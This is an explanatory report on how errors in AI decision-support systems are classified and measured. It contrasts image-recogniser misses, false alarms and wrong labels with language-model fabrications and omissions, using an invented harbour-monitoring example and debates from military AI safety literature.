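# Misrecognition and fabrication in AI decision support: how the failures are classified, measured and bounded

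## What AI decision support does and what counts as a failure

AI decision support is machine-learning software that helps a person make a decision and leaves the decision to that person. Such a system flags, ranks, summarises or recommends. It may outline a possible tumour on a scan, list the ships in a channel that are on course to collide, or condense a long file into a page. Hospitals, traffic centres and armed forces use these systems, often in safety-critical work, where a wrong output can lead to injury or death.

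Decision support systems date from the 1970s, according to *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), a survey of military systems by Wood, Robbins and colleagues. The early ones relied on intricate decision trees, chains of questions that specialists wrote by hand. Developers now mostly train the software on large amounts of data instead, and training extracts the patterns that hand-written rules used to spell out.

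Decision support tools can help operators in vessel traffic services, the shore centres that watch and direct shipping near ports. IALA's *Producing Requirements for the Core VTS System* (2025), a guideline from the international body for marine aids to navigation, defines a decision support tool as one that assists the decision-maker, and a decision-maker as a person or group with the authority to decide. The tool estimates the risk in a traffic situation. If the risk passes a preset level, the tool can suggest ways to reduce the danger and raise an alert, graded from caution through warning and alarm to emergency alarm. The operator then decides whether to radio the ship.

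A system that acts alone has no such operator. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) excludes physical control, such as guiding a missile in its last seconds or steering a swarm of drones, from decision support because no human is using the output to make a decision. The distinction depends on use, so similar components can fall into either category. Wood and colleagues cite the Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile whose software learned from more than 800,000 frames of target images and can lock on to a fixed target in an emergency without an operator. Similar software would be decision support if it presented its output to an analyst. The analyst could catch a mistake before it had consequences, but might also fall into automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it. Partly for this reason, Wood and colleagues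 think that decision support raises more varied problems than weapons with narrow autonomy, whose problems mostly concern reliability.

### Recognisers and generators

The jobs AI does in these systems include spotting tanks or aircraft in sensor feeds and drafting briefings. The drafting is done by large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text how to produce more of it. The two jobs need differently built components.

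A recogniser assigns its input a label, a location or a score from a fixed set of possibilities. Given an image $x$ and a list of $K$ labels that its developers chose in advance, it computes a score for each label, $s_1(x), \dots, s_K(x)$, usually between 0 and 1. A detector does this for many regions of the image and draws a box round each region that scores high enough. A recogniser can only report labels on its list, so one that lists only tankers, tugs and fishing boats cannot report a submarine. Recognisers can also work on data other than images. According to the accounts that Wood and colleagues draw on, Israel's Lavender system is a recogniser that gives each person a risk score based on phone metadata, social media connections and changes of address.

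A generator composes open-ended output, such as text, piece by piece. A language model has a fixed vocabulary of words and word fragments. At each step it computes a probability for every one of them, given the input $x$ and the text so far; the software picks one, adds it and repeats. The probability of a whole text $y_1, \dots, y_T$ is the product of the steps:

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_T \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

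A text generator chooses each piece of text from a fixed set, much as a recogniser chooses a label. With a vocabulary of 50,000 pieces, a text of 100 pieces can take $50{,}000^{100}$ forms, or about $10^{470}$. A tester can list every label a recogniser could give and mark the correct one for each test image. A report has many correct versions and too many wrong ones to list, so someone has to break the text into separate claims and check them.

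Working systems combine vision models and language models. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* (2026), an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes a US military platform in which vision models find possible targets in drone and satellite video and put each in a yellow box on the user's screen. Analysts then validate the labels. According to a former technology chief of the programme whom CSIS cites, language models in the same platform can take in thousands of these detections, look for patterns over time and help analysts develop courses of action. Developers often train a vision model for one task on data from one domain, while they train a language model on web text, books and code.

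### The harbour watch

A simpler version of this pairing will serve as the running example. The harbour is invented.

Its authority watches an approach channel day and night. Cameras on shore feed images to a recogniser, which marks each vessel it finds with a box, a score and one of six types: tanker, cargo ship, passenger ship, fishing boat, tug or pleasure craft. Software passes on the marks that score above a threshold, each with its time and position. A language model receives these marks and the shipping documents (sailing plans, arrival notices and cargo manifests), but not the images. It writes a half-page report for the duty officer, who decides whether to let a ship in, hold it outside, send a patrol boat or close the channel.

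Most of these parts exist in real traffic centres. IALA provides for cameras that help staff detect, recognise and identify vessels, databases that hold sailing plans and cargo, and machine learning to analyse such data. Maritime authorities also make such decisions, and *Bridging the Gap Between Image Restoration and Navigational Safety in Hazy Conditions* (2026) calls visibility distance the core parameter by which they set traffic restrictions and temporary channel closures. The combination of parts goes a step beyond some current work. In *LEAS*, Stach and Koch (2025) present an AI demonstrator whose evaluators come from the German traffic centres at Travemünde and Warnemünde. It detects risky situations mainly from nautical charts and the positions that ships broadcast, and it has no camera recogniser or report-writing language model.

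### Misses, false alarms, wrong labels, fabrications and omissions

The recogniser in the harbour can fail in three ways, which together make up recognition error, and the language model can fail in two more. Fabrication is also called hallucination or confabulation.

| Error | What happens | In the harbour |
|---|---|---|
| Miss | Something is there and gets no mark | A small fishing boat crosses the channel in haze, and no box appears |
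| False alarm | A mark appears where there is nothing of the kind | The crest of a wave gets a box and the label "pleasure craft" |
| Wrong label | A real object gets a mark of the wrong type | A tanker gets the label "cargo ship" |
| Fabrication | The text presents as fact something that neither the source material nor the world supports | The report mentions a radio call about engine trouble; no document records one, and nobody made one |
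| Omission | The text leaves out a relevant fact that the source material contains | The manifest lists flammable liquid, and the report does not mention it |

Borderline cases need a rule before anyone can count them. A tanker labelled "cargo ship" is one wrong label, but it is a miss for an officer looking only for tankers and a false alarm for one looking only for cargo ships. If the language model then writes "one cargo ship inbound", the sentence is false, but the marks support it, so it is a recognition error repeated in the report, not a fabrication. A language model can also misstate a document it received, as the chatbot described in Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) may have done when it got the ship's cargo wrong. The resulting claim has no support, so it is a fabrication by the definition above, although a person who made the same mistake would probably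 call it a misreading.

Some alerts are accurate but useless. In an example from Stach and Koch, the software detects a vessel on an unusual course, apparently leaving its traffic lane and heading for an offshore wind farm. When the vessel turns out to be the wind farm's maintenance boat on its way to work, the software drops the alert about the course and lowers the one about the wind farm from warning to caution. The software had measured the course correctly, so the course alert was a false alarm only if the tester is counting needless interruptions rather than faulty measurements.

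### Error rates, thresholds and calibration

An error rate is the number of errors $e$ divided by the number of opportunities for error $n$, under stated conditions. Counting errors requires knowing the truth. To find the misses, for example, a person has to search the images for boats without boxes. What counts as an opportunity depends on the type of error. For misses, the opportunities are the vessels present. For false alarms, they could be the marks the recogniser made, the images with no vessel in them or the hours of the watch, and each choice gives a different rate for the same night. For fabrication, the tester can count either statements or whole reports. If one statement in a ten-statement report is invented, the error rate is one in ten by statements but one in one by reports. To count omissions, the tester must first judge which facts in the documents were relevant.

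A system's operating conditions, meaning the range of inputs and circumstances its builders intend it for, matter as much as its failure counts. For a camera system that recognises vessels, these conditions can be defined fairly exactly by light level, visibility in kilometres and minimum vessel length. They are harder to define for a language model that will respond to any request. Probasco and colleagues want military users to confine such tools to a defined set of tasks, since operators are otherwise likely to use them for untested ones.

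A recogniser's error rates also depend on its threshold, the score $\tau$ that a mark must reach before the software shows it. Raising $\tau$ removes some marks and adds none, so misses can only rise or stay level, and false alarms can only fall or stay level. Lowering $\tau$ does the reverse. A miss rate is therefore of little use without its threshold, because the harbour could reduce misses by setting $\tau$ so low that the software marks nearly everything that floats. Alerts have thresholds too, and IALA recommends that traffic centres fix these in their agreed operating procedures, even though the software should allow managers to adjust them.

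Calibration is agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Formally, $P(\text{correct} \mid \text{score} = s) = s$, so about eight in ten marks with a score of 0.8 should be correct. Calibration differs from accuracy. A recogniser that gives every mark a score of 0.5 and is right half the time is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help the officer tell correct marks from incorrect ones. When scores do help with this, the software can use them for abstention, which means giving no answer in doubtful cases and passing them to a person.

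Calibration is harder to define for a generator. A language model assigns probabilities to the next piece of text. "The cargo is grain" and "she carries grain" state the same fact, but the model may give them very different probabilities, so neither number is the model's confidence in the fact. A tester has to get that confidence another way, for instance by asking the model to state it in words or as a percentage.

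### Bounds and distribution shift

A measured rate describes a test. A bound is a claim about the system: its true error rate $p$, under the stated conditions, does not exceed a limit $U$. Every bound carries a confidence level and a set of assumptions. Statisticians write

$$P(p \le U) \ge 1-\alpha,$$

where $U$ comes from the test data. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the method produces a limit that holds in at least 95 per cent of repeated tests. A test without a single error does not establish a rate of zero, since a rare error may simply not have come up. And the arithmetic usually leans on an assumption that it cannot check, namely that the test cases are a fair sample of the cases the system will meet.

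Distribution shift, a difference between the data used to build or test a system and the data it processes in use, breaks that assumption. Probasco and colleagues give the example of software that finds flooded buildings in overhead images. A model trained on images of Houston would not necessarily do well in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different.

In the harbour the commonest shift is the weather. Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility*, set out a standard model of haze, which researchers use to make artificial training images:

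$$g(x) = f(x)\,t(x) + A\,(1 - t(x)).$$

Here $f(x)$ is the brightness of a point in the clear scene, $t(x)$ is the share of its light that gets through, $A$ is the brightness of the haze and $g(x)$ is the brightness the camera records. If a point on a boat and a point on the water beside it have the same $t$, the haze term cancels when their recorded values are subtracted, leaving $t$ times the true difference. As $t$ falls towards zero, the boat fades into an even grey. If the developers trained and tested their recogniser on clear days, its measured miss rate applies to clear images and not to the hazy ones the harbour camera now records.

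Language inputs can shift too. Probasco and colleagues warn against using software that analyses sentiment in one dialect of Arabic to judge social movements across the Middle East, and Wood and colleagues worry that audio software poorly trained on local speech could flag a harmless expression as suspect. The harbour's language model might receive a manifest in an unfamiliar layout. This need not happen on the same night that fog obscures the cameras' view, because neither change affects the other component's input.

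### The question in dispute

Suppose the authority tests its recogniser in fog and it performs poorly. A member of the harbour board concludes that AI is not good enough for this work and wants to remove the language model as well. Or the language model invents a cargo, and the board loses confidence in the cameras.

When the recogniser misses a boat, the report will probably omit it even if the language model works correctly, so the officer has good reason to distrust the report. But the missed boat is not direct evidence of how often the language model invents things when its inputs are sound, which is what the board member claimed to know.

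Wood and colleagues argue that criticism of one type of system "will not always transfer" to another. Bias based on people's appearance is a serious worry for facial recognition but hardly arises for software that analyses speech, where dialect is more likely to cause problems. Some criticism may still transfer between the harbour's two components. Both learned from data, both can receive inputs unlike that data, and a supplier who tested one carelessly may have done the same with the other. This leaves open whether a poor result on one should count against the other, and by how much.

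## The view that misrecognition and fabrication are one kind of error

One answer is that a poor result on either component should count against the other, because both use patterns from training data to predict which output fits an input. Heidy Khlaaf is a safety engineer and the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of military AI. In a remark in the institute's *The Destruction in Gaza*, she said that "AI outputs are not facts; they're predictions." On this view, a missed boat and an invented radio call are both predictions that turned out wrong.

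The mathematics of training gives this view some support. When developers train a recogniser to assign labels, or take a language model through its first and longest stage of training, they usually adjust it to make the same quantity small:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i \log P_\theta(y_i \mid x_i).$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's adjustable numbers, $x_i$ is a training input and $y_i$ is the output paired with it in the training data. For the recogniser, $x_i$ is an image and $y_i$ its label, while for the language model, $x_i$ is a stretch of text and $y_i$ the piece that comes next. The sum falls as the model gives more probability to the outputs in the data. Neither version has a term for whether an output is true of a case outside the data, and both models still produce an output when the input is unfamiliar. A theorem also links errors in generated text to errors in yes-or-no classification.

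Sometimes one output contains both errors. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (2025) tests BLIP2 and Kosmos2, two models that describe images in words, and counts a car as detected whenever the word "car" appears in the caption. If the photograph shows no car, that caption is both a false alarm and a fabrication, and a tester seems to gain nothing by choosing between the names.

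### Cummings's case against generative AI in weapons

M. L. Cummings (2025), in *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, treats the two errors together to argue for a ban. She divides AI into symbolic systems, which follow rules that people write, and connectionist systems, or neural networks, which learn associations from data. Image recognisers and generative models are both connectionist. She adds that connectionist systems are non-deterministic, giving different outputs for the same input on every run. This claim is too strong, because a trained recogniser normally gives the same image the same scores each time, and a language model can also give the same output if the software always picks the most likely next piece of text.

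She then ranks the demands of a job in four levels of increasing uncertainty: skills, such as keeping a drone in balanced flight; rules, such as staying inside an area; knowledge, or planning when no rule fits; and expertise, or judgement when much is unknown. She argues that software handles the first two levels well but that no drone yet manages the others. A component that fabricates adds more uncertainty. In her example, a drone labels a truck as a tank with high confidence, which may be harmless on a reconnaissance flight but not on an attack.

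No public data exist on generative AI in weapons, so Cummings uses data on self-driving cars, whose crashes companies must report to the US government. In March 2023 a car operated by Cruise ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. Its sensors had detected the bus, but the software failed to identify it correctly and in effect filtered out the rear section. Missed detections like this one account for about 10 per cent of the crashes in the federal data. In a false detection, the car brakes hard for an object that isn't there, and the vehicle behind hits it. Cummings estimates that false detections cause twice as many crashes as missed ones, but says the exact number is unknown.

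She calls the false detections hallucinations. She says that, as with generative AI, researchers do not agree on why or when they happen or how to reduce them, though suspected causes include shadows, partly visible objects and a low sun.

These figures are shares of crashes, not error rates. A car that brakes for a shadow on an empty road causes no crash, so it isn't counted. The data show that both recognition errors can hurt people, but not how often a recogniser makes either one, and they include no generated text. Cummings's comparison with language models therefore rests on the resemblance between two errors in which a system asserts something unreal. A missed bus is not an error of this kind, and at this point she doesn't call it a hallucination. Later she widens the term when she asks for a national research programme on hallucinations, "aka confabulations or predictive errors", across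 connectionist AI. Predictive errors include the missed bus, and the one-kind view depends on this wider usage.

Cummings's chart plots many systems on two axes. The horizontal axis shows non-determinism, or how readily a system gives different answers to the same input. The vertical axis shows safety-criticality, or how likely people are to be badly hurt or killed if the system fails. Robot vacuum cleaners are along the bottom, and vision software that tracks a player's body in a video game is at the bottom right. Self-driving cars and autonomous aircraft are near the top, just below generative AI in weapons, which has the highest risk. She shades the lower half as negligible risk, the upper left as moderate and the upper right as significant.

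She places recognisers and generators on this chart by judgement, with no line between them, although she says that measured estimates of uncertainty could replace the horizontal axis. A weakness of the present axis is that a recogniser making the same fatal mistake every time would move left, towards moderate risk, because it is consistent.

Cummings concludes that governments and other bodies should prohibit generative AI from controlling, directing or guiding weapons until researchers can model and predict hallucinations. She also wants physical test ranges where developers can expose safety-critical systems to real conditions. She considers generative AI unready for weapons "even as an assistive tool" that leaves the decision to a person, because frequent false information would overload the people checking it and make automation bias more likely. She extends this objection to every safety-critical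 system, which would rule out the language model in the harbour.

### Khlaaf's argument and the two figures of 50 per cent

In PBS's *The Hidden Dangers of AI in Modern Warfare* (2026), an interview dated 18 March, Khlaaf starts with the recognition models that armed forces already use. She says that until a few years ago military AI consisted of models trained for specific tasks on specific data, and that even these performed poorly. Maven, the US platform whose vision models draw boxes round possible targets, was 50 per cent accurate on average and as low as 30 per cent in some situations. The US Air Force thought one of its targeting models was 90 per cent accurate, but in practice the figure was 25 per cent. Khlaaf says commercial general models are much less accurate than purpose-built military ones, so in her view armed forces that adopt large language models are replacing a poor tool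 with a worse one.

Earlier that month, Khlaaf had used the figure of 50 per cent in describing fabrication instead. *Key Questions on the Role of Technology* (Hendrix, Jahangir and Lennett, 2026) published a written statement by her on 5 March, which also appears on AI Now's website. In it she writes that generative AI algorithms fabricate outputs, "often at a rate of 50% accuracy".

The 50 per cent in the interview refers to Maven's vision models, which are recognisers, and the 50 per cent in the statement refers to generative AI, including large language models. The statement gives no source for its figure and does not say whether it counts claims, answers or whole documents. Neither text describes a test comparing the two kinds of system, though a reader who sees both figures could easily conclude that someone had measured them and found them equally bad. In a later interview, Democracy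 Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* (2026), Khlaaf gives a range of 30 to 60 per cent for the accuracy and reliability of AI in warfare, without separating the two types.

She also compares Maven's 50 per cent to flipping a coin. The comparison works for yes-or-no questions whose answers are equally likely. With the harbour's six vessel types in equal numbers, random labels would be right one time in six, and random boxes on an image would hardly ever land on a boat. A recogniser that is right half the time does far better than chance but may still be unfit for safety-critical work. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) offers a more useful standard in the safety integrity levels that engineers use to grade protective systems. Even the lowest level allows at most one failure in every ten times the system has to act. Counting detections is not the same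 as counting the times a system has to act, but one error in two is far above one in ten.

### From the better-suited system to the worse-suited one

Khlaaf's argument doesn't need the second 50 per cent. In its most careful form it compares two systems on one task, under the same conditions and with the same way of counting errors. Let $p_S$ be the error rate of the system built for the task, $p_G$ the error rate of a general model and $L$ some level of error:

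$$p_S \ge L \ \text{ and } \ p_G \ge p_S \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p_G \ge L.$$

If the purpose-built recogniser gets at least 40 per cent of cases wrong in fog, and the general model does no better, the general model also gets at least 40 per cent wrong. A low error rate for the recogniser would not set an upper limit on the general model's errors. Nor could we infer how well the recogniser performs from a bad result for the general model.

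Most of the doubt concerns the second premise, that general models do worse. Khlaaf told PBS that a lot of research supports it, but named none. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) say that narrowly tailored military models are more effective at a given task, but one of the two works they cite for this is a magazine article about small language models. The captioning test gives more direct evidence, since BLIP2 and Kosmos2 did far worse than a detector adapted to finding vehicles from the air and often produced many false positives. The comparison is fair, but it covers only one task and two models from 2023.

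Recognisers with general training also do badly on unfamiliar images. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of detectors on 3,316 frames from military sites in France and Norway. The images were not public, so no developer could have trained on them. The detectors only had to tell people from vehicles, but the best reached an average precision of just under 30 per cent. Average precision reflects both misses and false alarms across confidence thresholds. Further training on civilian drone footage improved results on images taken from the air but worsened them on images taken from the ground.

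Detectors can perform worse when they have more labels to choose from. Tsourveloudis (2026), in *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?*, studied detectors that search for whatever a user names. On aerial images containing 86,558 objects, the best detector found 21,408 and made 47,058 false detections. Another, Grounding DINO, found only 218 when it had to consider all 80 categories. Its score rose about fifteenfold when the list held only the categories present in each image, 3.2 on average. Neither study tested a model built for its task, so they show the weakness of general training but not how much better a specialist model would have done.

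Even if its second premise holds, the inference covers only a general model doing the recogniser's job. The harbour's language model writes reports, which the recogniser does not do, so there is no $p_S$ for that task. A claim about fabrication therefore needs a further premise about causes. Khlaaf supplies one in the Democracy Now! interview, saying that AI will fail, make a false recommendation or fabricate an output in a situation it does not recognise. Khlaaf and West say that deep neural networks "cannot solve tasks outside of their data distribution", and that training models for general tasks adds to the ways they can fail.

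"Cannot" is too strong, because the detectors that Liezenga and colleagues tested found some military vehicles after training on civilian data. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that unfamiliar inputs tend to raise the error rate of both types of system. After the recogniser had failed in fog, that claim would give the harbour board a good reason to test the language model on unfamiliar manifests, but the board could not use it to predict the error rate. Khlaaf does not call the systems alike. In the same interview, she describes military AI as a chain of different algorithms, each with its own flaws.

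### Sorting errors by their source

If both errors are wrong predictions, it makes sense to sort them by cause. Cummings describes two sources of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the process that produces the data, and researchers generally think that more training cannot remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, so better data or a better model can reduce it. She treats distribution shift as a reason to worry about epistemic uncertainty. Distribution shift deserves separate treatment here because it can make the usual measurements misleading.

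One way to measure the first two is to train $M$ models separately and compare their predictions $p_1, \dots, p_M$ for the same input. Cummings mentions such groups, called deep ensembles, among the methods for detecting hallucinations. Let $\bar p$ be the average prediction, and let $H(p) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$ measure in bits how undecided a prediction is. Then

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m D(p_m \,\|\, \bar p),$$

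where $D(p_m \,\|\, \bar p) = \sum_y p_m(y)\log_2 \frac{p_m(y)}{\bar p(y)}$ measures how far one model departs from the average. The first term on the right estimates aleatoric uncertainty and the second epistemic uncertainty.

Suppose two models judge whether a patch of sea contains a boat. If both give a probability of 0.5, the total uncertainty is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. If one gives 1 and the other 0, the average is still 0.5 and the total is still 1 bit, but all of it is epistemic, and more training data might settle the disagreement. In unfamiliar fog, both models might give 0 when a boat is present. Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty would then both be zero, even though both models are wrong.

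The same three sources can explain the missed fishing boat and the invented radio call:

| Source | Missed fishing boat | Invented radio call |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in the data | Haze leaves too little contrast for anyone to find the boat in the image | Some ships radio about engine trouble and some don't, and the documents give no clue which |
| Lack of knowledge | The training images included few boats that small | The training text included few reports of uneventful nights |
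| Distribution shift | The developers trained on clear days, and tonight there is fog | The manifest has a layout that the training documents did not |

An engineer can often narrow down the cause by changing one thing at a time. If a person can't find the boat in the image either, more training on such images will probably not help, and the harbour needs a different sensor or a system that abstains. If the system misses fewer boats after training on small ones, lack of knowledge was part of the problem. Putting the manifest into a familiar layout tests whether the original layout explains the radio call. The one-kind view is useful in practice because the same diagnosis suggests similar repairs for both components.

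The first row fits the two errors less well. Haze can destroy information the recogniser needs, but the contents of the documents are not in doubt, and they include no radio call. Noise explains why the language model could not determine whether anyone had called, but not why it wrote that someone had. A report that left the subject out would have been correct. Cummings is also cautious about the classification. She attributes the link between hallucination and epistemic uncertainty only to some researchers, and notes that the two sources of uncertainty can be hard to separate in neural networks.

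### Older models, unlike tests and the demand for prediction

One objection to Cummings's fabrication rates is that they come from older models and from tests that measured different things. She cites 28.6 per cent for GPT-4 in scientific writing, 58 per cent for ChatGPT 4 in legal analysis and a range of 33 to 79 per cent that OpenAI reported for what were then its latest models. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and developers have released several generations of models since. In one study she cites, in which the model could draw on retrieved documents, changing only the task raised the rate from 27.6 per cent for news summaries to 68.6 per cent for turning data into text.

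She replies that a lower average would not make hallucinations predictable. She accepts that nobody can eradicate them, but she wants a way to tell when one is likely and how large the error will be, and she says no reliable method exists for either. If a car's false detections were more likely in tunnels because of shadows, for instance, engineers could fit brighter headlights.

Suppose the harbour's language model writes 1,000 reports and 10 contain a fabrication, an overall rate of 1 per cent however they are distributed. If all 10 are among the 50 reports based on manifests in an unfamiliar layout, the rate is 20 per cent for those 50 and zero for the rest. An officer who knows this can check just those 50 and have a chance of catching every fabrication. If the 10 are scattered at random, 50 checks will cover an average of 0.5 fabrications, and the officer has to check all 1,000 reports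 to have the same chance.

With this reply, Cummings's argument no longer depends on the age of her figures, but the reply also sets a demanding condition. Engineers accept some parts that fail unpredictably as long as they fail rarely enough, and one fabrication in a million reports might be tolerable for the same reason. Predicting failures would also take separate work for each component. A visibility forecast could help the officer anticipate missed boats, but not which manifests are likely to produce an invented radio call.

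## The view that each type of system fails in its own way

If the two components need separate forecasts of failure, there is a case for classifying their failures separately too. Wood and colleagues make this case by asking what can go wrong with each type of software that armed forces use or may soon use. Software that predicts when aircraft need maintenance can suffer from survivor bias. A catastrophic fault often destroys the data along with the aircraft, so the software learns mainly from faults that aircraft survived. A language model that summarises regulations may instead replace a legal term with one that means much the same in conversation but not in law. These problems need different remedies, since recovering more data from wrecks would not make the summaries more exact.

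Wood and colleagues conclude that people should name the type of system they mean and avoid the word "AI" as far as possible. They warn that rules written for AI as a whole may be unworkable. Their central claim is that a criticism of one system will not always apply to another. This claim is modest, since it would be true even if most criticisms did apply. They give no general test for when a criticism carries over, but their examples suggest that the second system must share the feature that causes the problem. In the harbour, a complaint about narrow training data can apply to both components, but only the language model can invent a radio call.

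### Recognition errors and fabrications compared

| | Recognition error | Fabrication |
|---|---|---|
| Range of wrong outputs | 42 combinations in the harbour | No complete list |
| Usual cause | The image holds too little evidence, or one thing looks like another | The model writes something plausible where its input has no answer |
| Conditions that make it worse | Fog, darkness, distance, small vessels | Gaps in the documents, questions they do not answer |
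| Warning sign for the user | A low score, or a box round empty water | Often none, because the invented sentence reads like the others |
| How to establish the truth | Look at the image, or compare it with radar | Check each claim against the documents, and sometimes against the world |

The 42 combinations come from a grid that testers call a confusion matrix. It has seven rows for what is there (one of the six vessel types, or no vessel) and seven columns for what the recogniser reports. Of the 49 combinations, 7 are correct. The other 42 are 6 kinds of miss, 6 kinds of false alarm and 30 wrong labels. The authority can go through all 42, decide that labelling a tanker as a pleasure craft is worse than the reverse, and test the dangerous ones more heavily, but nobody could draw up such a grid for the written report.

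Wood and colleagues argue that nothing ties a language model's choice of the next piece of text to the truth, so they regard all its output as fabrication, much of which happens to be true. They therefore reject a claim by the software company IntraFind that its document tool iFinder, which the German armed forces use, cannot hallucinate because it works from validated data. Their account explains why a model can still fabricate when it works from good documents. But because it counts every sentence as a fabrication, it gives every language model a fabrication rate of 100 per cent and doesn't help the duty officer decide which sentences to check.

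The contrast in warning signs is weaker than the table suggests. A low score may alert the officer to a wrong label or a false alarm, but a missed boat has no box or score, so the officer gets as little warning of it as of an invented radio call. The contrast in the last row is better supported. An officer who doubts a box can look at the picture, but someone has to go through the night's recordings to establish that nobody radioed about engine trouble.

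### Classifications of fabrication

Researchers who study automatic summaries often divide fabrications into intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, and extrinsic hallucinations, which add to it. A report that lists coal when the manifest lists grain contradicts its source, while the invented radio call is an addition. The division is useful to a checker, who can expose a contradiction with one line of the manifest but must search every document to be sure of an addition. It doesn't show whether the added statement is true, and it doesn't apply when there is no source, as when the officer asks the model a general question about fighting oil fires.

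Another division separates text that is unfaithful to its source from text that is false about the world, and published definitions of hallucination differ on which they cover. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024), a study of speech recognition, adopts a definition that covers text "unfaithful to the provided source input". *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of medical language models, defines hallucinations as responses that seem convincing but are factually incorrect. If the report correctly guesses that a tanker flies the Liberian flag, which appears in none of the documents, the sentence is a hallucination under the first definition only, and a test for truth would miss it. If the manifest wrongly lists grain and the report repeats it, the sentence is a hallucination under the second definition only, and a test for faithfulness would miss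 it.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) prefers the word "confabulation" in its 2024 profile of generative AI risks. The term covers false or erroneous content that a system presents confidently, including text that departs from the input or contradicts what the system wrote earlier. An example is a harbour report that calls the channel clear in its first line and blocked in its last. Because the term covers both unfaithful and false text, readers cannot tell from a confabulation rate which of them the tester counted. It is also unclear whether a false statement counts if the model hedges it with "possibly", since the definition refers to confident presentation.

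Farrow and colleagues go into much more detail, with thirteen types of error drawn from published work on medical language models:

| Group | Types | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Facts and evidence | Evidence fabrication, overgeneralisation, overconfidence | Citing a study that does not exist |
| Diagnosis | Wrong diagnosis, additional diagnosis | Diagnosing diabetes from a history of stomach pain |
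| Treatment | Treatment error, missed contraindication, dosage error, threshold error | Advising 2,000 mg of paracetamol for a mild headache |
| Urgency | Over-triage, under-triage | Telling a patient with chest pain to wait a few hours |
| Missing content | Omission, failure to seek information | Leaving out a warning not to stop a drug abruptly |

The types and examples come from the paper, but the grouping is this report's. To check that the types mattered, the researchers used a language model to insert errors into medical answers and asked twelve reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, to judge 117 pairs of original and altered answers. In 80.3 per cent of the reviews, the reviewer thought the error would change the diagnosis or the patient's care. The two reviewers of each pair agreed in 69.2 per cent of cases. Most of the disagreement was about evidence fabrication, overconfidence,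 additional diagnoses and over-triage, which may mislead a reader without altering the main treatment.

Several of the thirteen failures resemble recognition errors, although all thirteen occur in generated text. Over-triage is like a false alarm, under-triage is like a miss, and a wrong diagnosis is like a wrong label. The list also leaves out causes. A model that recommends a harmful drug to a pregnant patient may have failed to use the pregnancy information in its input, or it may have learned something false about the drug, and an engineer would handle these problems differently.

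*Medicine for artificial intelligence* (2025) tries to identify the causes by proposing a manual of 45 AI "disorders", modelled on the manuals doctors use, and suggests treatments for each. It splits hallucination into several disorders, including memory errors, faulty integration of sensor data, misinterpreted prompts and poor document retrieval. This is an extreme form of classifying failures separately, and its basis is weak. The manual was developed through successive drafts that language models helped to write, without a consensus of experts, and nobody has yet measured whether two engineers using it would reach the same diagnosis.

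### Speech recognisers that write sentences nobody spoke

Speech recognition is hard to place in any division by type of system. It is a recogniser's task, since each recording has essentially one correct transcript, but many current systems use a generator to do it. OpenAI's Whisper, released in 2022, is the best-studied example. Its encoder converts sound into numbers, and its decoder writes text from them. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, describes the decoder as a language model that works from the encoder's output.

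Koenecke and colleagues tested Whisper on interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. They cut nearly 40 hours of audio into 13,140 segments of about a sentence each and ran them through Whisper twice, in April and May 2023. Invented text tended to change from one run to the next, so they looked for segments where the two transcripts differed by several words and were longer than what the person had said. They then checked these by hand and confirmed inventions in 187 segments, or 1.4 per cent of the total. This is probably an undercount, because the method misses any invention that came out the same both times. Of the transcripts with inventions, 38 per cent contained something harmful, such as violence, a made-up health condition or a link to a website nobody had mentioned.

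In one segment the speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". Whisper wrote "Take the bread and add butter" and then a sentence about combining softened butter in a large mixing bowl. On the second run it wrote the same opening, but followed it with an invented sentence about dipping sticks in egg wash. A single output from Whisper can therefore contain both a wrong label ("Take" for "pick") and a fabrication (the mixing bowl).

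The usual measure of speech recognition, the word error rate, does not separate them:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of words spoken, $S$ the number the system replaced with others, $D$ the number it left out and $I$ the number it inserted. The last three correspond to wrong labels, misses and false alarms. In the first transcript of the bread sentence, $N = 6$, $S = 2$ and $D = 0$. The invented sentence about the mixing bowl has nine words, so $I = 9$ and the word error rate is $11/6$, or 183 per cent. Without that sentence it would be 33 per cent. Koenecke and colleagues object that such a measure hides how differently these errors affect readers. Someone who sees "orchestra violence" can work out that the speaker said "orchestra violins", but an invented sentence can permanently change how a reader sees the speaker.

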